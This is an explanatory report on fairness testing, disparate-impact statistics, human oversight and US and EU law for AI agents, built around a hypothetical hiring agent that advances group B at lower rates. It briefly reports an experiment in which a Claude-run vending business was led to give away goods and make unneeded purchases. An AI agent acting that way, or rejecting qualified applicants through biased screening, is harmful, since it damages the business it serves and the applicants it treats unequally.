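# Fairness Testing, Disparate-Impact Monitoring and Human Oversight of Deployed AI Agents

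## What do fairness testing, impact monitoring and human supervision of AI agents involve?

Fairness testing, disparate-impact monitoring and human oversight are ways to find and correct unequal treatment of groups of people by automated systems. A fairness test examines a system before release, often by feeding it cases that differ only in a sign of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Monitoring counts the decisions a system makes in use and compares the results between groups. Human oversight gives a person the means to stop, change or reverse what the system does. These methods are older than modern AI. US guidelines have asked employers to keep selection records by race and sex since 1978, and engineers wrote about humans in control loops in the 1960s.

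AI agents are the newer element. They are built on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, but they take actions or make decisions over one or more steps rather than only answering questions. Companies use them to screen job applicants, recommend credit decisions and sort patients, often faster than people can review the results.

### A hiring agent as the example

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen 10,000 job applications a day, half from group A and half from group B. The agent reads each application, looks up any other information it needs, and either advances the applicant to an interview or sends a rejection. It advances 50% of group A, which is 2,500 people a day, and 38% of group B, which is 1,900. If group B advanced at the same rate as group A, 600 more of its applicants would reach an interview every day.

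Before release, the employer could have run a matched-set test, making copies of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and checking whether the decision changes. The share of sets in which it changes is the flip rate. Because nothing else differs between the copies, a consistent pattern of changes points to the group signal as the cause. But the test covers only the applications that the testers thought to include, and the flip rate can be close to zero while the 12-point gap remains. For example, the agent might mark down any break in employment, and such breaks might be more common in B. Swapping the names doesn't remove the breaks, so the flip rate would be close to zero and B would still advance at 38%. This would be a case of disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

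A count of outcomes catches that case because it includes every applicant's actual career. But it can't explain the gap, since the same 50% and 38% could come from a reaction to names, from the penalty on career breaks or from a real difference in qualifications. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a general form of this limit: processes with different causal structures can produce identical joint statistics for group, decision and true outcome, so no test that uses only those statistics can tell them apart. Counting also reveals a gap only after the agent has made its decisions. By the time the employer has one day's figures, the agent has rejected 3,100 members of B.

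A person with the authority to stop the agent can respond to things that no test or tally covers, such as an applicant's complaint or a refusal that makes no sense. But that person would struggle to notice the disparity by reading files, because no single file contains a rate. Reading them all would also take too long. At two minutes each, a day's applications would take 333 hours, a full working day for more than 40 people.

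### The impact ratio, and whether chance could explain it

The simplest summary of the gap is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For B it is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Adverse impact is the employment-law term for disparate impact. To reach this screening threshold, the agent would have to advance 40% of B, or 100 more people a day.

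Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical. When numbers are small, a single applicant can change the result. With 50 applicants in each group, the example's rates mean that 25 members of A and 19 of B advance, a ratio of 0.76. If one more member of B advanced, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the employer would meet the rule.

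The pooled two-sample z-test is the usual way to ask whether chance could explain a gap. It starts by supposing that the two groups have the same true selection rate, estimates that rate from everyone together, and then expresses the observed gap in units of the variation that random sampling would produce:

z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) ]

Here a and b are the two groups' selection rates, n and m are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the true rates were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, and statisticians conventionally call a result beyond those values significant.

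With 1,000 people per group, p is 0.44, the denominator is 0.0222 and z is 0.12 / 0.0222, or about 5.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. With 50 people per group and the same rates, the denominator rises to 0.0993 and z falls to about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. At these rates, z passes 1.96 with about 132 people per group, which the hiring agent processes in less than an hour.

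The ratio and the test measure different things and can lead to different conclusions. If the agent advanced 50% of A and 42% of B, the ratio would be 0.84 and the agent would pass the four-fifths rule. But with one day's 5,000 applications per group, z would be about 8, and 400 fewer people from B would advance than if B had A's rate. An employer that looks only at the ratio would miss this. The z-test's 5% false-positive rate holds only for one look at the data, so an employer who repeats the test every morning needs a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone checks.

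### Four measures of fairness

The impact ratio measures departure from equal selection rates, a condition that researchers call demographic parity or statistical parity:

P(advance | A) = P(advance | B)

Demographic parity is easy to compute because it requires no judgement about who deserved to advance, but this also leaves it open to a serious objection. Hardt and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They add that this can happen without ill will when a system has little training data on one of the groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives further examples in which the group rates are equal but individuals are plainly treated unfairly.

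Equal error rates bring in the right answer. Call an applicant qualified if they would do the job well. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the agent advances, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it advances. Hardt and colleagues use the name equalized odds for the condition that both rates match across groups:

P(advance | qualified, A) = P(advance | qualified, B)
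P(advance | unqualified, A) = P(advance | unqualified, B)

Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only that qualified people have the same chance of advancing whichever group they belong to. If the agent advances 80 of 100 qualified applicants from A, it should advance 80 of 100 from B.

Calibration applies to scores. Suppose the agent gives each applicant a probability of being qualified. The scores are calibrated if, among the people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be qualified, and if this holds separately in A and in B:

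P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B) = s

When the output is only yes or no, the corresponding condition is predictive parity, which means that the share of advanced applicants who are qualified (the decision's precision) is the same in each group. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score with many values can still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

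The remaining approach assesses fairness to individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* states the principle that a system should classify two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task, but "similar" is hard to define. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a causal definition, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a measure that follows from this definition, the fraction of individuals whose predicted result would change if their group did. The flip rate in a matched-set test is a related, practical measure, but it is narrower because changing a name changes only one signal, while belonging to another group might also have changed a person's school, address or work history.

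Equal treatment of individuals and equal selection rates are separate properties. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) disputed a published claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent, and showed that a system can easily satisfy demographic parity while violating counterfactual fairness. For example, an agent assessing 100 matched pairs might advance only the A copy in ten pairs, only the B copy in another ten, and treat the copies alike in the other 80. The selection rates would be equal, but the flip rate would be 20%.

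### Why the measures conflict

In general, no agent, however good, can satisfy all of these conditions together, and the running example shows why. Suppose the base rates, the shares of applicants who are qualified, are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Suppose also that the agent is equally accurate for both groups, advancing 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

| Per day | Group A | Group B |
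|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Qualified | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Qualified and advanced | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 500 | 700 |
| All advanced | 2,500 (50%) | 1,900 (38%) |
| Share of the advanced who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The selection rates are again 50% in group A and 38% in group B, but this agent has equal error rates in both groups. In A, 80% of the people it advances are qualified, compared with only 63% in B, so it fails predictive parity. It also fails calibration if we treat "advance" and "reject" as a score with two values.

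Tuning the agent moves the problem elsewhere. Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the quantities together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the base rate and PPV is the precision. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, which matches A's false positive rate. If B must also have 80% precision and the agent still advances 80% of B's qualified applicants, B's false positive rate must be (0.3 / 0.7) × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 8.6%, so the two groups' error rates are no longer equal. Keeping B's false positive rate at 20% would require a true positive rate of 187%, which is impossible. Lowering it to 8.6% also has an effect that an employer might not expect. The agent now advances 1,500 members of B, or 30%, and the impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.60.

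Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scores can meet three fairness conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified members of both groups, and the same average score for unqualified members of both groups. Even approximate versions of these conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

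This work was prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white ones. When base rates differ that much, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

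Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) observe in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the impossibility applies to a single output, whereas a system can produce both a score and a decision based on it. In the table above, applicants the agent advances could be scored 0.80 in A and 0.63 in B, and those it rejects 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. These scores are calibrated because, up to rounding, each equals the true share of qualified people among those who receive it. A common cutoff of 0.5 then reproduces the decisions in the table, with equal error rates. This is consistent with Kleinberg's theorem, because the average score of qualified applicants still differs, at 0.68 in A and 0.52 in B. Reich and Vijaykumar show that such scores exist only when the available data are informative enough for the cutoff in use. Even then, the precision of the decisions differs between the groups.

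The choice of measure remains open. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the true positive rate and an employer about precision, while US enforcement agencies begin with selection rates. In this example, a perfect screener would advance 50% of A and 30% of B, and so fail the four-fifths rule by more than the flawed agent does. That is a fair criticism of the rule only if the "qualified" label correctly identifies who is qualified. If the employer bases the label on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated members of B, then the base rates, error rates and calibration will be wrong too. Selection rates do not depend on the label, which is a good reason to compute them even where they are a poor definition of fairness.

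### What changes when the decision-maker is an agent

Most of these measures were developed for systems that take in one record and return one score. An agent may search for information, summarise it, compare candidates, score them and then decide, and small disparities at each step compound. If group B passes each of five successive steps at 95% of group A's rate, the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so the process fails the four-fifths rule even though every step passes it. The EEOC guidelines call for evaluating the total selection process first, and then its components if the total shows adverse impact. Employers can evaluate an agent's intermediate steps only if they keep a record of them.

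Tools let more information influence an agent's decisions. An employer may remove names from applications, but an agent with web access can still find a photograph or club membership that reveals an applicant's group. Even without tools, hiding group membership is a weak protection because other features often predict it. Hardt and colleagues call these features redundant encodings.

An agent's conduct also depends on where it works and with whom. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The experiment did not measure fairness, but it suggests that a test result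 from one workplace may not hold in another. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents challenge two assumptions behind the European Union's AI Act, that a system has clear bounds at deployment and that its level of risk stays fairly stable afterwards.

Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so an agent may advance an application and later reject the identical text. The variation between runs on identical input is the noise floor, and testers need to know it to interpret a flip rate. If 5% of decisions change when testers resubmit the same application, a 5% flip rate in matched sets is no evidence that the name mattered.

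A test result applies only to the version tested, and the supplier may replace the underlying model a month later. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast the traditional approach, which evaluates fairness once on a fixed set of data, with treating fairness as a property that develops while the system runs. They also distinguish between the average of all outcomes so far and the system's current tendency. Suppose the hiring agent advances 50% of both groups for 30 days and an update then cuts B's rate to 38%. The impact ratio on the first day after the update is 0.76, but the ratio for all decisions since launch is still 0.99. That overall ratio takes 150 days from the update to fall to 0.8, by which time 90,000 fewer members of B have advanced than would have at the old rate. Cano and colleagues also separate monitoring, which only observes and estimates,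 from enforcement, in which a mechanism overrides some decisions to keep the measure within a target range.

At high volume, even small differences between groups become statistically significant. With 5,000 applications per group in one day, a difference between rates of 50% and 48% gives a z of 2.0. The employer will detect almost any gap and must decide which gaps are large enough to act on.

### In, on and out of the loop

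The terms for a human's role in an automated system come from control engineering and the military. A loop is a repeating cycle in which a system measures something, decides and acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the phrase back to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) describes an intermediate position. In the passage quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, the Air Force expects humans to be increasingly "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. An Air Force colonel gave part of the reason in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, explaining that one pilot per aircraft could not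 continue and that one person should instead take charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely fly themselves.

Weapons policy then fixed the meaning of the terms. Human Rights Watch defined all three positions in a 2012 report on "killer robots", and in the same month the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which it last updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the popular "loop" phrases. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. These definitions may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update of the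 directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

For the hiring agent, a human in the loop means that a recruiter must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent sends invitations and rejections by itself while a recruiter supervises and can stop or reverse them. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the agent as it works.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to give up this vocabulary, and part of the argument applies well beyond weapons. Whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrase "in the loop" also sets no standard for how much the person must contribute. In hiring, the definition of the loop matters for fairness.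 Suppose a recruiter interviews everyone the agent advances and makes the final choice. The recruiter is in the loop if the process is hiring an employee. But the agent rejects 5,600 applicants a day, 3,100 of them from B, and the human is out of the loop for these applicants because nobody looks at any of the rejections.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as requiring at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, partly because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment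 Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. When people rely this heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions itself and to supervise it accordingly.

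## What does the law count as disparate impact, and who has to check for it?

Under US law, an impact ratio of 0.76, like the hiring agent's, is grounds for an inquiry but not in itself a violation. The employer is liable only if it cannot justify the practice behind the gap, or if it refuses a fairer practice that would work equally well. The federal government largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law during 2025 and 2026, but Congress did not change the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue, and states and cities can still apply their own rules. The EU instead gives specific duties to the companies that build high-risk AI systems and to those that use them.

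### From Griggs to the three stages of proof

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this ban also covers unintentional discrimination. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test as a condition of employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway because Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

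The EEOC and three other federal bodies built on the ruling in 1978 with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. An employer might show that scores predict later performance, that a test samples the work, or that it measures a trait the work depends on.

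In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court held that these figures were not enough, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the imbalance and disprove the employer's business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and reversed the ruling on justification, putting the burden of proving business necessity on the employer.

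A claim that reaches trial now has three stages. The applicant must first prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. One day of the hiring agent's decisions would be enough to prove a gap. Identifying the practice is harder when an agent searches, summarises, scores and decides in one run. Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that keeps no record of its agent's intermediate steps may therefore have to defend the entire agent.

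The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the agent marks applicants down for career breaks, the employer would need a reason to think that such breaks matter for this job. Title VII does not define the quoted phrase, and much of the current federal dispute is about how demanding it is.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Suppose a version of the agent that ignores career breaks selects equally good workers and advances 45% of group B, while still advancing 50% of group A. The impact ratio would rise to 0.90, and 350 more members of group B would advance each day. An employer that knew this and kept the old version could be liable even though the penalty on career breaks was related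 to the job.

### The federal government's change of position

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact claims, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports. The order objected that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the EEOC's approach was constitutional. The office concluded that it was not in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9.

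In its constitutional argument, the Office of Legal Counsel says that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears liability for its statistics may start choosing people by race to improve them. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored the others. The Office reasons that because the government may not itself discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers into doing so. To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office reads its disparate-impact provisions as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that adopted a similar reading of part of the Voting Rights Act.

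The Office proposes three changes, one for each stage of proof:

- **Causation.** Applicants must identify the specific practice and give plausible facts connecting it to the disparity when they file the case, and then prove the connection later.
- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they are arbitrary.
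- **Alternatives.** Applicants must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claim fails.

Under these rules the employer in the example would probably win. It could argue that favoring recent experience serves a reasonable purpose, and it would not need a study showing that career breaks predict poor work. If the fairer version of the agent cost more to run, the employer could reject it for that reason.

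The emphasis on intent matters especially for AI because an employer that buys an agent may not know that it penalises career breaks, and is even less likely to have chosen it for its effect on group B. Under *Griggs* that ignorance is no defence, but under the Office's reading it would make the required inference of intent hard to draw. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows writes that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody can adequately explain, and that the test for any screening device under disparate-impact law is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can apply that test without knowing anyone's motives.

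### Kim and Johnson's reply

According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a November 2026 response that the Office misstates the standard of proof, ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also point out that the Office's opinions do not bind anyone outside the executive branch.

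Kim and Johnson have the stronger case on what the statute means. Title VII lets an employer keep a gap of any size if the practice is justified and no equally effective alternative would reduce the gap. This counts against the Office's description of the EEOC's approach as a qualified mandate for racial proportionality. The hiring agent could lawfully continue at a ratio of 0.76 under those conditions. *Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with a reading based on intent, because the Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Office replies that the finding was doubtful because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced its written test on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes intent plausible, but the Court did not rely on it.

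There is little evidence about incentives on either side. *Ricci* is one case in which a city employer made a race-based decision because it feared a lawsuit. The Court corrected the error under existing law, holding that the city had violated Title VII by discarding the exam results without a strong basis for expecting to be liable.

The constitutional question is less settled than the statutory one, and the Court expressly declined to decide it in *Ricci*. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The current Court could adopt some or all of the Office's limits. Until it does, judges hearing private cases are free to reject them.

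### The end of the federal guidelines

On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The change does not remove liability under Title VII. The commission's regulatory agenda had projected that it would take effect in January 2027.

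Without the guidelines, employers no longer face the detailed validation standards, which the Office of Legal Counsel criticised for listing up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single kind of study. But National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the guidelines also gave employers an accepted method of proving business necessity. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer will still have to prove business necessity, with less certainty about what a court will accept. Courts may continue to treat the old validation principles as persuasive, so the article advises employers to keep their records.

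Those records will matter more because the government will collect less information. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted on December 8 to end the annual reports in which large companies break down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. The reports covered employees and could not have shown how an agent treated applicants, but investigators often used them to decide which employers to examine. Lucas says the commission can still subpoena such data during an investigation, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

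### Credit decisions

The federal change goes further in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate. Since 1977, the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, had included an "effects test" under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its results. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed the test, effective July 21. The new rule states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

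A lender whose agent approves 50% of one group and 38% of another is therefore no longer subject to a federal credit regulation that treats that gap as possible discrimination. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, and a lender could still be liable for it if its agent responds to a name or another sign of race. It is also unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, which allows disparate-impact claims under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities*.

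### State and city rules

New York City has the most specific testing requirement. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using the tool. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

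The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the hiring agent's 0.76 and still comply. Publishing it puts some pressure on the employer, because rejected applicants and their lawyers can read the figure. But the city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, so the law covers only tools whose output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

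Penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely imposed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are a poor way to find violations of this law because applicants seldom know that a tool made the decision.

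Other states have mostly extended their discrimination laws to AI:

- **California.** Regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not order employers to test for bias, but a court may consider whether they did, and how well.
- **Illinois.** HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for one, and requires notice that AI is in use.
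- **Connecticut.** SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state.
- **Colorado.** The legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, SB 24-205, and in 2025 postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Employers there should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

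State law can differ greatly from the new federal position. Illinois's phrase "has the effect of" refers to results, so the employer using the hiring agent could be liable there regardless of what it intended.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most of these rules assume that the employer made the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, will test what happens when applicants sue the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its hiring platform rejected him many times. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their applicant screening to it.

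On May 16, 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

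Workday answered with two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the nationwide classes, which it says would take in millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the three features at issue came from two companies that trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In the other filing, Workday asks the judge to break up the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence that its AI scored the members. If the judge agrees, those applicants would have to sue individually. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

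Workday's point about configuration has merit. Disparate-impact law requires a particular practice, and applicants ranked by a feature did not face the same practice as applicants to an employer that had switched it off. Workday's claim that it made no decisions is weaker, because software that determines which candidates an employer sees also determines the outcome for those it leaves out. Establishing whether Workday's features did that requires records of which features were active and what they did to each application.

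A vendor may also be the only party able to detect some disparities. With 50 applicants in each group, an employer cannot rule out chance as the cause of a gap like the hiring agent's, but a vendor can if it pools the results of 20 such employers hiring for similar jobs. If the law makes only the employers responsible, the vendor has less legal reason than they do to look for these disparities.

The federal change of position has little direct effect on the 15,000 age claims because they fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address disparate-impact liability under that Act. The proposed race and sex classes are at greater risk if courts adopt the Office's reasoning.

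### The EU's AI Act

European equality law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. The law forbids an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone has proved discrimination. Its high-risk category includes, with limited exceptions, AI systems for recruitment, for assessing individuals' creditworthiness and for emergency patient triage.

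The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Checking for bias often requires data on people's ethnicity or health, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act therefore permits providers to process it for this purpose under strict conditions, one of which is that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

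Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a problem few laws name. For the hiring agent, an approval button would not be enough if recruiters lacked the information to question a rejection.

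Under Article 26, an employer that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to think that the system endangers fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so an employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.76 has to judge for itself whether that is reason enough to suspend use.

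Under the 2024 text, these high-risk duties would begin to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. A Commission proposal does not change the law until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so employers should check the date in the current consolidated version of the Act.

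## How can an agent be tested for unequal treatment before it is deployed?

New York's audits compare outcomes between groups, and the EU's AI Act leaves the choice of test largely to the provider. Neither explicitly requires a test of whether a name alone changes a decision. A matched-set test can check this easily, because a tester can submit the same application to an agent under as many names as needed. Separating the effect of a name from the agent's own inconsistency is harder, and one common method of doing so reports a disparity even when there is none.

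### From résumé studies to agents

The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with distinctively White or Black names to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with Black names received callbacks about 6.5% of the time, about 3.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies and found that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies the same design to applicant-screening software.

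An agent is easier to test this way than an employer. An employer who receives the same résumé six times will soon become suspicious, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't recognize the earlier copies. The tester can therefore directly compare the agent's responses to all the copies of one case, and can also resubmit an unchanged copy to see how much the responses vary when the case stays the same.

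A tester writes cases that contain no sign of the applicant's group, attaches names that signal different groups, submits each copy several times in separate sessions, and compares what the agent does. The most detailed published example is *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers hiring, lending and medical triage. Its cases are invented profiles of 40 to 75 words with no name, pronoun, age or location, and no school or employer that would suggest a group. *AgentFairBench* then gives each profile six names, one for each combination of male or female with White, Black or Hispanic. It uses five names per combination so that no single name stands for a whole group.

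They also vary how strong the cases are. An agent will probably advance an outstanding candidate and reject a hopeless one whatever their names, so borderline cases are the most likely to reveal a difference. In hiring, the benchmark's main model advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones. A test of only strong candidates would have found almost no flips, even if the model reacted to names.

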